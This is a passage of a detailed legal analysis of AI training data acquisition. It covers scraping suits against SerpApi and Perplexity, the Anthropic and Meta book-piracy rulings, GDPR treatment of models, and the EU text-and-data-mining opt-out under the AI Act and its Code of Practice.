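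On 20 July 2026, eleven days before the ruling in Reddit's case, Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Google's suit. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismisses Google's DMCA anti-circumvention claim v. SerpApi* (2026), she permanently dismissed the claim over results pages that contain nothing copyrighted, because section 1201 protects only copyrighted works. She allowed Google to try again on pages with copyrighted parts, for which it had alleged no facts suggesting that SearchGuard controls access to those parts with the copyright owners' authority.

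Google filed an amended complaint on 10 August that dropped its arguments about Shopping and Maps results and added licensing terms (Southern, 2026, *Google Amends SerpApi Suit With Content Licensing Terms*). The case now rested on three contracts (Rijo, 2026, *SerpApi asks judge to end Google's scraping case over three unseen contracts*). Gonzalez Rogers dismissed this version too, on 9 November, but did not rule that SerpApi's scraping was lawful (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*). Google had until 30 November to supply the missing details about licences, ownership and particular content, or lose the case for good.

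Engelmayer wrote that the July decision in Google's case was "not to the contrary" of the one in Reddit's. Google had only asserted that it held licences, whereas Reddit described what its agreement with Google required. This explains why the July decision differed, but the November decision is harder to explain this way, because by then Google had added licensing terms and Gonzalez Rogers still wanted more. The three contracts may have been weaker than Reddit's, or Gonzalez Rogers may be applying a stricter test. Neither judge has to follow the other, and appeals from New York and California go to different courts.

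Google is also in an awkward position as a plaintiff because, to win, it has to prove that other people own parts of its results pages and wanted it to keep bots out.

### The customer who ran the query

Most AI companies that use scraped data do not run the scrapers. In January 2026 Perplexity argued that the case against it should end for this reason. According to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims* (2026), the company said that the ban on circumvention does not cover people who merely help with it or benefit from it, and that Reddit cannot hold a company liable for buying scraped data.

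Engelmayer found that Reddit had accused Perplexity of more than buying from SerpApi. Section 1201(a)(2) covers those who supply a circumvention tool, and section 1201(a)(1)(A) covers those who use one. According to Reddit, Perplexity set the parameters for each search and ran the queries itself, which would make it a user of SerpApi's tool.

Four days later, the Ninth Circuit ruled in Perplexity's favour in the Amazon case, because the shopper using Perplexity's assistant was the one who accessed Amazon. The two decisions concern different statutes, but in both, the person who directs a tool is responsible for what it does. Perplexity supplied the tool in Amazon's case and allegedly used someone else's in Reddit's.

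This leaves open how far liability reaches beyond companies that call a scraper's software directly. The developer that bought a finished collection containing Ines's post chose no pages and sent no queries, so it could argue much more convincingly than Perplexity that it merely bought data. A developer that gave the vendor a list of sites and a schedule would be somewhere in between. Companies that want to avoid liability under section 1201 now have a reason to know less about how their suppliers work, which is bad for provenance.

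### The case for SerpApi, and Reddit's two files

SerpApi's chief executive, Julien Khaleghy, wrote in a post quoted by SerpApi (2026) that millions of people built Reddit by posting "publicly, freely, and in good faith", and that Reddit now wants to make money from what they wrote. Masnick objects that Reddit has no copyright in its users' posts, that SerpApi scraped Google and not Reddit, and that none of the companies Reddit sued had signed Reddit's deal with Google. Techdirt's *Reddit's 'AI Scraping' Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025) describes the suit as a threat to everyone who reads public pages with software. Search Engine Journal similarly argues that if Google's theory succeeds in its own suit, any platform that displays licensed material could use the DMCA to bar software from pages that people can read freely.

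Section 1201 has no general exception for fair use, so this worry is serious. A researcher who bypasses a bot test to study how a platform ranks posts could face the same claim as SerpApi, even if copying the posts would be lawful. Engelmayer's answer to the ownership objection is a sound reading of "any person injured", but it does not protect the researcher.

On 28 August SerpApi filed counterclaims accusing Reddit of breaking antitrust law. The central allegation, as reported in *Reddit faces antitrust counterclaims over $60m Google-only crawler deal* (Rijo, 2026), is that since 1 July 2024 Reddit has served Google a robots.txt file that permits crawling and everyone else one that bars every crawler from the whole site. A comment above the ban says that Reddit believes in an open internet but not in the misuse of public content.

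Outsiders have checked part of this. On 4 July 2024 a managing director at the consultancy Merj used a Google testing tool that fetches pages as Google's crawler does, and received the permissive file. Microsoft confirmed that Bing stopped crawling Reddit because of the change. DuckDuckGo, Qwant and Mojeek also lost access to new threads, according to SerpApi, and Mojeek's chief executive described the effect as "killing everything for search but Google". Reddit had promised to keep giving the Internet Archive access, but SerpApi says Reddit ended that access in August 2025.

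SerpApi argues that Reddit's motive was commercial. Reddit locked out the other crawlers six months before SearchGuard existed, so during those months it had no technical measure it could now describe as protecting its users' copyrights. Reddit's lawyer told the court that Reddit makes no DMCA claims about 2024.

The gap is good evidence about motive, but section 1201 doesn't depend on motive, and a company may install a lock to protect its income. Motive matters more to the antitrust claims, but SerpApi would also have to show that Reddit has monopoly power in some market and gained or kept it by improper means. That is difficult because American law usually lets a company choose whom it deals with. Smaller search engines have probably suffered more from the two files than SerpApi, which got Reddit's posts through Google.

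The counterclaims were still undecided in early December. In November Perplexity gave up trying to hire the law firm Proskauer Rose after Reddit objected that the firm had once represented Reddit, according to Law360's *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In Reddit Data-Scraping Suit*. If the case reaches discovery, Reddit may learn which other AI companies buy search results from the scrapers. Google seems to be having more success with engineering than with litigation, since Schwartz notes that it now stops many scrapers by other means.

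### Deleted posts

Reddit's claims are most strongly linked to its users by their ability to delete posts. When Judge Engelmayer accepted that scraping could harm Reddit's reputation, he paid particular attention to how it bypasses deletion. People write candidly on Reddit about addiction, fertility, trauma and mental health partly because they can take a post down later. If a scraper's customer keeps a copy after the user deletes the post, users may stop trusting the site.

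Shopifreaks' *Reddit's DMCA case against SerpApi and Perplexity survives dismissal* (2026) reports that Reddit's contracts require licensed buyers to delete flagged posts when users remove them. Ines had no such protection, because the forum had no contract with the vendor. A licence like Reddit's would have required the buyer to delete her posts once she removed them. Authors lose this protection when a scraper takes the same posts from a search results page.

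Being able to delete a post gives users less than consent would. A partner can remove a deleted post from its search results or retrieval database fairly easily, but not from a model that has already trained on it. Deleting a post does not end the permission its author gave on joining, because Reddit's licence from its users is perpetual and irrevocable. SerpApi also points to Reddit's privacy policy, which tells users that they are directing the company to share their information publicly. This is a weak answer to the complaint about deletion, since someone can agree to public sharing and still expect a deleted post to disappear. The policy is a stronger argument against any suggestion that users chose Google and OpenAI as the buyers of their posts. Reddit chose the buyers and would receive any damages.

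## Pirated books and unlawful data: does the way data was acquired follow the model?

Reddit and Google sued over how SerpApi reached their pages, but neither case settles what should happen to a model trained on unlawfully obtained material. American judges have dealt with that question most fully for books, because several AI companies took books from pirate sites.

### Anthropic's library

Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in August 2024. Judge William Alsup, who also decided X's case against Bright Data, set out the facts in his *Order on Fair Use* (2025). In early 2021 an Anthropic co-founder downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. Anthropic then downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis (LibGen) and two million from the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). In 2024 it grew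 uneasy about the legal risk and began buying millions of print books, often second-hand. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

Anthropic put all of these books into one central library, which it meant to keep forever. Engineers copied selections from it into training sets, cleaned the text and converted it into tokens. The authors argued that the finished models also held compressed copies of their books, and Alsup assumed for the purposes of the ruling that they did.

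American courts decide whether copying is fair use by weighing its purpose, the nature of the work, how much of it was copied and the effect on the work's market. Alsup applied this test to each use separately. He found that training was fair, whether a book came from a shop or a pirate site, because the models produced new text and the authors did not allege that Claude had given users copies of their books. Scanning the purchased books was also fair, because each digital copy replaced a paper copy Anthropic had bought. Building a permanent library from pirated copies was not fair, because each copy replaced one Anthropic could have bought. Buying the same book later would not undo the infringement, though it might reduce the damages.

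So a training copy could be lawful even though Anthropic had made it from an unlawful one. But Alsup doubted that any company could justify pirating a book that was on sale, even if it trained on the book immediately and then deleted it. He did not have to decide that question, because Anthropic had kept its pirated copies.

Anthropic had also resisted explaining which library copies its engineers reused, and had taken back a spreadsheet showing what went into its training mixes. Alsup held the resulting gaps in the record against the company and refused to approve copies made from the library for purposes other than training.

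### What the settlement reached

Anthropic settled before the trial over the pirated library. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved the agreement on 20 July 2026 (*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). Anthropic will pay $1.5 billion for 482,460 works, or about $3,000 each before costs and fees, four times the usual legal minimum of $750. It is the largest known settlement of an American copyright case, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several appeals have followed.

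The settlement covers far fewer works than the seven million copies Anthropic downloaded. Many of those were duplicates, and a book qualified only if it had a standard book number and its owner had registered the copyright in time. Owners of excluded books received nothing, but they can still sue.

According to the Authors Guild, Anthropic must also destroy the files it downloaded from LibGen and PiLiMi, and any copies made from them, unless the law requires it to preserve them. The settlement does not affect the models. When one author asked for their deletion, Martínez-Olguín replied that this went beyond the agreement. She also recorded Anthropic's statement that no part of either collection was in the training data of any model it had released commercially. Alsup had found that the company trained models on portions of both, so the two accounts are consistent only if those models were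 never released commercially. Neither the statement nor the settlement covers Books3. Authors keep any claims about Claude's output and about anything Anthropic does from 25 August 2025 onwards.

### Meta and ROSS

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated books. Chhabria treated downloading and training as parts of one use, so the purpose of training also justified the downloading. The pirate source might have mattered if Meta's downloads had helped the pirate sites, but the authors had no evidence of that. Meta won because the authors had not shown that its models harmed the market for their books, and Chhabria warned that authors with better evidence would often win. He postponed ruling on a claim that Meta had passed pieces of the books to other users while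 downloading them.

The way ROSS Intelligence obtained its data mattered even less. ROSS, a start-up, built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. After Thomson Reuters refused it a licence, ROSS hired LegalEase, which worked with a subcontractor to write about 25,000 training memos. They based thousands of the questions in these memos on Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in a judgment. In September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against ROSS. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) explained in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that ROSS had used the headnotes for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's and wanted to compete with it directly.

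Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court emphasized this was not a generative AI case, though lawyers expect its reasoning to be tested in pending AI suits. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea.

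### Which copies of a scraped page might be unlawful

Alsup did not rule on any copies Anthropic had made from blog posts, or any its scanning contractors had made, because neither side raised them. Both kinds of copy matter for data gathered through household connections, because the material is a web page and a vendor usually makes the first copy. Ines's forum post would be copied several times before it reached a model.

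| Copy | Who makes it | How the book rulings bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| The page as the scraper saves it | Vendor | Alsup would ask what the vendor wanted it for; Chhabria would look to the final use |
| The collection the vendor keeps and sells | Vendor | Hardest to defend, because the vendor trains nothing and sells the text itself |
| The purchased files, if the developer keeps them | Developer | Close to Anthropic's library if it keeps them for any future use |
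| Cleaned text and tokens | Developer | Probably fair use, unless the model repeats the post or harms its market |
| The model | Developer | The same, even if it holds a compressed copy |

The table omits the television that relayed the request because the device handles encrypted packets only for an instant. In 2008, a US appeals court held that a buffer lasting about a second was too brief to count as a copy.

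A developer that receives a vendor's files is itself making a copy, just as Anthropic did when it downloaded Books3, which someone else had assembled. It is less certain whether the developer is also liable for the vendor's copies. The Third Circuit did not need to decide when a supplier's copying counts as the customer's, because ROSS did not dispute on appeal that the acts of LegalEase and its subcontractor counted as its own.

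A court probably would not treat the scraped post like a pirated book. Alsup objected to piracy because it replaced a purchase, and Ines was not selling her post. The forum sent the page to anyone who appeared to be a reader. The vendor's disguise matters to the forum's claims over access, not to Ines's copyright. The comparison with piracy works much better if a vendor used one subscription and a thousand home IP addresses to copy a newspaper's entire paywalled archive, because the newspaper sells access to those articles.

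Ines would also struggle to recover anything. American law generally allows authors to claim statutory damages, which made the *Bartz* settlement so large, only if they registered the work before the infringement began. Few people register forum posts, and without registration Ines would have to prove a financial loss.

### When the data is about a person

Fair use is not a defense for a developer accused of misusing personal data. If Ines and her father live in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires anyone who processes information that identifies them to have a legal basis. Her post names his village, illness and medication.

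In 2024 the Irish data protection regulator took X to court for using Europeans' public posts to train its Grok model. X agreed never to use the posts it had gathered for this purpose over about three months. The regulator then asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, how the law applies to AI models in general. The Board answered that December in Opinion 28/2024, which guides regulators but does not bind courts.

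Developers that scrape the web usually rely on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that requires them to need the data for a lawful purpose and to show that people's rights do not outweigh it. The Board says that leaving out websites that object to scraping, for instance through robots.txt, can help a developer pass this test. The vendor in the example scraped such websites. Health information has stricter rules, which the Board did not analyse. One common exception to them covers information people have clearly made public about themselves, but it would not apply to the father because Ines wrote the post.

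The Board then considered what follows if a developer processed personal data unlawfully. Much depends on whether the model still contains that data. The Board considers a model anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that anyone could extract personal data from it, or obtain such data through queries, using any means they are reasonably likely to use.

If the model still contains personal data and the developer runs it as its own chatbot, regulators should judge case by case how far the unlawful training affects the later use. If another company deploys the model, such as a maker of software for care homes, the Board expects that company to have appropriately assessed whether the developer broke the law. The company should consider where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a violation, and it should look more closely if the model poses greater risks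 to people. A company that made no such checks would be in a weak position, but the developer's breach does not automatically make the deployment unlawful.

If a developer collected data unlawfully but then made the model anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to the model's operation, and the Board thinks the earlier breach should not affect it. This could reward unlawful collection, as long as the developer anonymized the model afterwards. But the developer could still be fined for the original collection, and it is difficult to demonstrate that a model trained on billions of web pages is anonymous. In the synthetic-data version of the example, the father's village was removed from the post before training, which would help the developer's case, although rewriting the post would also count as processing.

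In July 2025 the French regulator, CNIL, published guidance on deciding whether the GDPR covers a model. The guidance relies on testing whether attackers can extract personal data from the model. In May 2025 a court in Cologne had refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. In a summary proceeding, it accepted Meta's reliance on legitimate interests, partly because users could object. It reasoned that the legal ban on processing sensitive information about third parties applies once the person concerned asks the company to act. Under that approach, the father would have to discover that he was in the data before the ban protected him. Meta was using posts from its own platforms and had announced its plans, so the ruling gives less support to a vendor that took posts from a site that had refused permission.

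### Orders to delete a model

The Board accepts that a regulator may order a developer to erase the unlawful part of a dataset, the whole dataset or the model itself, if the measure is proportionate. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to destroy data harvested from Facebook users and any algorithms derived from it. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement.

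In 2021 the photo-storage company Everalbum agreed to delete face-recognition models trained on the photos of customers it had misled about the feature. A 2022 settlement required the company formerly called Weight Watchers to destroy models built on data its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted similar terms in 2023 over its face-recognition system.

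These companies had gathered the data from people they dealt with directly and could identify which models came from it. The developer that bought Ines's post had made her no promise. Her post is one document among billions, and removing it would change the model too little to notice. Retraining from scratch can cost many millions of dollars and would take a working product away from people who did nothing wrong. Researchers have methods for making a model "unlearn" particular material without starting over, but it is hard to confirm that the material is gone.

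Requiring a developer to replace its model is easier to justify when the violation is large. If a tenth of the training text came from a vendor that disguised its scrapers, a regulator could reasonably ask for a new model, and that prospect might lead developers to choose vendors more carefully. Enforcement would still be incomplete, because a developer cannot recall copies of a model it has published for download, and smaller models distilled from the original would remain in use unless the order also covered them.

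Copyright plaintiffs can also ask courts to order a model destroyed, as The New York Times did in its 2023 complaint against OpenAI. American courts may order the destruction of infringing copies, but under Alsup's ruling, a model whose training was fair use is not an infringing copy, regardless of how its developer got the books.

### "Our supplier assured us"

A developer accused of using unlawful data may answer that its vendor promised the data was lawful. There is a decent argument for giving that promise weight. No buyer can check the history of billions of pages, businesses rely on suppliers' promises for most things they buy, and the vendor is the one that lied. A strict rule would also favour the largest companies, which can afford to do their own crawling.

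The argument carries little weight on liability in American copyright law, because a person can infringe without knowing it. LawNext (2025) reports that the trial court in the ROSS case rejected ROSS's defence of innocent infringement. What a company believed matters more for damages. The notice sent to authors in the *Bartz* case gave a range of $200 to $150,000 per work. The minimum applies to infringers who had no reason to know they were infringing and the maximum to wilful ones, so a believable assurance could greatly reduce the damages. Under section 1201, liability may depend on whether the customer ran the scraping tool itself, as Reddit's case against Perplexity showed.

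A vendor can also agree to cover the developer's losses, but the developer can recover only what the vendor is able to pay. At the *Bartz* rate of $3,000 a work, a claim over 10,000 registered articles would come to $30 million, more than many scraping firms earn in a year.

The GDPR puts more of the burden on the buyer. A developer that trains on personal data needs its own legal basis, and a vendor's promise can't supply one. CNIL's 2024 guidance on reusing datasets sets a workable standard, under which the buyer should check that the dataset is not plainly unlawful but need not repeat the whole legal analysis. The buyer should confirm that the source is documented and that the data does not obviously come from a crime or a practice a regulator has punished, and should check whether it includes sensitive data.

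This check would not take long for the vendor's collection. The developer could draw a few hundred pages at random, look up each site's robots.txt for the day of the fetch in a web archive, and ask the vendor which network addresses it used. If the archive had saved the forum's file, it would show a refusal dated 1 May, before the page was fetched on 10 June. A vendor that keeps no addresses or dates would fail the check for that reason alone. The developer would learn less about the households, because a proxy company that tops up its pool from competitors may not know whose devices it used. A developer that skips the check because it would rather not know has a much weaker claim that it relied on its supplier in good faith.

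## The European opt-out from text and data mining

American judges decide after the fact whether copying for AI training was fair, while European Union law has a written rule for such copying. Article 4 of the Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market, adopted in 2019, requires member states to let anyone, including companies, copy works for text and data mining unless the rights holder has refused in advance. The Directive defines mining as any automated analysis of digital text and data that generates information such as patterns and trends.

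The miner needs lawful access to the work. *Text and data mining for AI training*, a guide by the law firm Hannes Snellman, takes this to include anything freely available online. The rights holder must also not have reserved the use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for online content. Miners may keep their copies for as long as the mining requires. If a rights holder has validly reserved the use, a model developer needs their authorisation, as the European Commission (2026) noted in its July response to a parliamentary resolution. Rights holders cannot opt out of the separate exception for scientific research in Article 3.

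The EU's Court of Justice has not yet decided whether training a language model counts as mining. On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar concluded in an advisory opinion that it generally does. The judges often follow such opinions but do not have to. The case began when Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. According to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Szpunar considered the questions about training hypothetical, because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles, and answered them only for completeness. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he also warns that some views on such matters are provisional.

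In November 2025 a Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the court refused to apply the text and data mining exception, because lyrics that stay in a trained model no longer serve any analysis. A developer can therefore infringe copyright even when no rightsholder has opted out.

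### From an exception to a duty

Article 53(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The policy must provide for identifying and respecting opt-outs under Article 4 of the Copyright Directive, using state-of-the-art technology where needed. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, though providers of models already on the market by that date have until August 2027 to comply. Open-source developers must comply too.

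Copyright claims are normally territorial, so a publisher would struggle to use German copyright law against copying done in Virginia. However, the preamble to the AI Act states that the Act's copyright duty applies wherever the copying took place, though the article that creates the duty does not mention location. *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright enforcement*, a post on the copyright blog The IPKat, argues that the duty is a condition for selling a model in Europe rather than an attempt to apply EU law abroad, so it does not matter whether the training was lawful where it happened. Similarly, a toy sold in France must meet EU safety standards wherever it was made.

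The duty is broad but demands fairly little. The Act requires a policy, so one missed opt-out does not necessarily breach the Act, and publishers have no right to damages under it. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from providers and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. There is little public sign so far that it has used these powers over copyright. Stanciuc (2026), in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*, reported that the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire about Google's opt-out from AI search, with answers due on 28 August, but the questionnaire does not concern training.

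### The Code of Practice

The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice, written by independent experts, on 10 July 2025. Developers can sign it to show how they meet their duties under the Act. Its copyright chapter has five measures.

| Measure | What signatories promise | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Policy | To write a copyright policy, keep it up to date and put someone in charge of it | Publishing a summary is optional |
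| 1.2 Lawful access | Not to circumvent effective technical measures such as paywalls, and not to crawl sites that European courts or authorities recognise as persistent commercial infringers | Covers crawlers the signatory runs or has others run for it |
| 1.3 Reservations | To obey robots.txt and other agreed machine-readable protocols | Covers the same crawlers |
| 1.4 Outputs | To take steps against infringing output and forbid infringing uses | Does not concern collection |
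| 1.5 Complaints | To name a contact and deal with well-supported complaints within a reasonable time | The company judges complaints about itself |

Measure 1.3 goes somewhat further than the robots.txt standard, under which crawlers are only "requested" to comply. Open Future (2026), a think tank that works on open access to knowledge, notes that the other protocols it covers must come from a European or international standards process, or from a broad agreement at EU level. Signatories must also publish information about their crawlers. Publishers complain that opting out harms their place in Google's search results. The Code encourages signatories with search engines to prevent this, but does not require it.

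Lawenda points out that signing the Code does not amount to compliance with copyright law, and that rights holders can still reserve their rights by other appropriate means. A developer could follow every measure in the Code and still lose in court over a reservation made outside robots.txt.

The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral, but no large Chinese developer. Google signed but warned about departures from existing EU copyright law. Meta declined, and its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainty and of measures that went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and called the copyright rules an overreach. Companies that don't sign still have the duty under Article 53, but must show the Commission that they meet it in some other way.

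### A list that has not appeared

There was no agreement on which protocols, besides robots.txt, signatories must obey. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* mentions two protocols designed for Article 4, the TDM Reservation Protocol and TDM·AI, and two broader metadata schemes with their own opt-out vocabularies, C2PA and IPTC PLUS. Unlike a signal in a website's file, a label inside a photograph can travel with the picture, provided nobody strips it out.

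On 1 December 2025 the Commission opened a consultation on which opt-out protocols should count. It extended the deadline from 9 to 23 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on guidance on machine readable opt out protocols*. Under the plan described in SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*, interested parties would discuss the options in workshops, with the Code's signatories invited by default. The Commission would then publish a list and review it at least every two years. *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?*, a report on the results by the picture agencies' association CEPIC, explains that the Commission wants protocols that are technically feasible and broadly accepted.

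According to Lawenda, the Commission had not published the list by October 2026. At the end of September it had instead announced a wider consultation on copyright, including AI's use of protected works, with responses due on 3 November (*EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation*, The Brussels Times, 2026).

In November, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic said they would honour a single robots.txt group as an opt-out from training by all of them, according to TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan*. AI developers may therefore settle the opt-out format before the Commission does.

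### What counts as a reservation

European courts disagree about how a rights holder must express a refusal, as the rulings described by Lawenda and by Wolters Kluwer's *EU copyright law roundup* show.

| Court | Form of refusal | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg Regional Court, September 2024 | A ban on bots in a photo agency's terms | Might be machine-readable, a remark that did not decide the case |
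| Amsterdam District Court, October 2024 | A robots.txt that excluded only certain AI crawlers | Not sufficient in a case about a news monitoring service |
| Budapest Court of Appeal, December 2024 | robots.txt | A machine-readable objection, in a case about a search engine |
| Danish Maritime and Commercial Court, reported in late 2025 | A notice on an ordinary web page | Valid, with no need for robots.txt |
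| Hamburg Higher Regional Court, December 2025 | The photo agency's ban, on appeal | Not machine-readable |

In the most closely watched case, heard in Hamburg, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German non-profit that published a list of 5.85 billion image addresses with captions. To build the list, LAION downloaded one of Kneschke's photographs from an agency's website and used software to check that it matched its caption. The agency's terms barred visitors from using "automated programs, applets, bots or the like" for any purpose. According to the law firm CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig*, the appeal court held that this covered text and data mining even though the terms never mentioned it, but did not accept that the ban was machine-readable. The court required a reservation that software could understand and act on,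 not just read, using the technology of 2021, when LAION copied the photograph.

That reasoning could give a different answer today, since a language model can easily interpret a site's terms. Szpunar's opinion is consistent with this. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reports that Szpunar accepts robots.txt, including Google's own Google-Extended setting, and would accept a reservation in a site's terms if current crawlers can reliably understand it. A refusal that was invalid in 2021 might then be valid in 2026 with the same wording.

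Kneschke would probably have lost in any case, because the appeal court also let LAION rely on the research exception, which has no opt-out, according to HLC's *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*. A non-profit can therefore compile a list that includes works whose owners have opted out. A company that later downloads the pictures needs its own exception, which for commercial training is Article 4. Germany's Federal Court of Justice scheduled a hearing for 3 September 2026, according to CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026). It is due to rule on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

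National versions of Article 4 also differ, as Lawenda's comparison of five countries shows. Germany recognises only machine-readable reservations for online works, Poland also asks for metadata, and Slovakia's text doesn't require any particular form, although courts have to read it in line with the Directive. A developer who trains one model on pages from all five countries has to satisfy the strictest reading in each.

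Whether an opt-out written in plain prose counts may matter very little for ordinary websites. Lawenda found terms that refuse mining or AI training on fewer than one site in a thousand, and counting them would add only about 5% to the number of German opt-outs. For images it could matter a great deal. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* found that 60% of its samples from the 50 largest hosts came from sites whose terms prohibit scraping. Lawenda looked for clauses about mining or AI, while the image study looked for any ban on scraping. The Hamburg appeal court's reading of the agency's terms suggests that the image study's broader count may be the relevant one.

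Under the Amsterdam ruling, a file that excludes only certain AI crawlers may not bind the others, in which case a site has to name every crawler or block them all. In Lawenda's study, between 20% and 42% of the sites that opt out by naming crawlers, depending on the country, name only one operator's crawlers. Under the court's approach, those sites may have refused only that operator.

### Who made the reservation

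Article 4 refers to reservations by rights holders, but website operators usually write robots.txt. The Hamburg appeal court attributed the agency's reservation to the photographer, Kneschke, because the agency held a licence from him. The same argument could apply to a forum whose members license their posts to it, so the forum's robots.txt might well count as Ines's reservation even though she never saw it.

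Lawenda considers it legally open whether platform defaults, such as the one Shoptet set for its shops, count as reservations. The Directive requires an express reservation, and a setting is hard to call express if the owner has never opened the menu. The owner did choose the platform, however, and can change the line. The question makes little difference to a developer's crawler, because a default line looks exactly like one the owner typed, and the Code commits signatories to obey both. It would matter in court, where a developer that had ignored a default could argue that nobody had reserved anything.

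### Three versions of Ines's post

In the original example, a developer buys the post from the vendor that fetched it through a stranger's television. Under Article 4, it does not matter whether the television's owner agreed. If the forum's robots.txt named only GPTBot and CCBot, the vendor could cite the Amsterdam ruling to argue that its own scraper was allowed to access the forum.

The forum's block on data-centre addresses may help it more. Cornelißen reports Szpunar's view that developers must not circumvent technical protection when they collect training data. If a court accepted the block as effective protection, the vendor would not have had lawful access and the exception would not apply, whatever robots.txt contained. But the block may not count as effective, because any home connection gets through.

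The developer makes its own copies of the purchased text, so it needs the exception too, and Article 53 does not limit its duty to pages that its own crawlers fetched. The Code's crawling measures are narrower. They cover crawlers that others run on a signatory's behalf, so they would apply if the developer had ordered the crawl, but probably not if it bought a finished collection. A March 2025 draft would have committed signatories to reasonable efforts to find out how the collectors of outside datasets had treated robots.txt, but the final version dropped this. A signatory can therefore keep its commitments under the Code and still train on the post, even though the legal duty applies.

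Suppose the developer buys no data, and its own crawler finds the post on the ad-funded site that copied the forum. That site's robots.txt does not block any crawlers, so a crawler that follows the Code collects the page. The ban on pirate sites does not protect the post, since European courts are unlikely to have heard of this site.

The forum has a better argument under the Directive, because Article 4 lets rights holders reserve the use of their works, not of particular web addresses. Rights holders have tried to do this. In a case about AI and music that a Munich court decided in July 2026, the claimant had reserved its entire repertoire in the legal notice on its own website, according to the judgment, LG München I (2026). A crawler that finds the same songs elsewhere does not encounter that notice. If such a reservation covers copies on other sites, developers have to recognise works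 as well as read opt-out files. For near-identical text, they could do so while removing duplicates. If it does not cover those copies, anyone can remove an opt-out by copying a page to another site. The duty under the Code, at least, does not cover this copy.

A site may opt out after its content has been collected. For example, an archive saves a forum thread in March 2025, when the forum is open to every crawler. The forum opts out on 1 May, and a developer trains on the archive the following January. The archive's copy was lawful when it was made, but the developer makes new copies, and Article 4 does not specify the date for judging the reservation.

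A rights holder can argue that each copy needs the exception, and that by January the forum had reserved its rights. A developer can reply that nobody could assemble a stable dataset if its legal status changed with every edit to a robots.txt file. Hungary's version of the rule gives this reply some support, because it requires an objection in advance. The rights holder's reading seems slightly better, because the Directive's condition applies to copying, not crawling. Complying is also practical, since developers can filter an archive by sites' current robots.txt files. The Code, however, covers how crawlers behave when they visit a site, and contains no commitment to check again before training.

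An opt-out made after training has even less effect. The Commission's 2025 guidelines do not require developers to retrain models that were on the market before August 2025 if retraining would be impossible or disproportionate, although developers must disclose and justify not doing so. In practice, the duty to respect opt-outs applies to a developer's next model.

### Objections from both sides

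Authors' organisations object that the opt-out wrongly puts the work on authors. A novelist has to find out that the right exists, express it though no authority has settled on a format, and persuade every site that carries an extract to do the same. Few authors can tell whether a developer complied. Szpunar answers that they can consult the training-data summary required by the AI Act, which the next section examines.

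In July 2025 a coalition of European authors', performers' and publishers' organisations called the Code and its accompanying documents a missed opportunity. Many of these groups would prefer an opt-in, under which developers ask permission first and pay. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted to call for new rules protecting creative works from AI training (Euronews, *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright*, 2026).

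A right to refuse is more useful if the holder can use it to negotiate. The competition scholar Thibault Schrepel doubts that publishers can. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (2026), a critique of Szpunar's opinion, he counts 34 assumptions about the market, 18 of them without a source, and notes that no competition authority has found that publishers can bargain with Google. A newspaper that depends on Google for readers may leave its pages open even if it dislikes how they are used.

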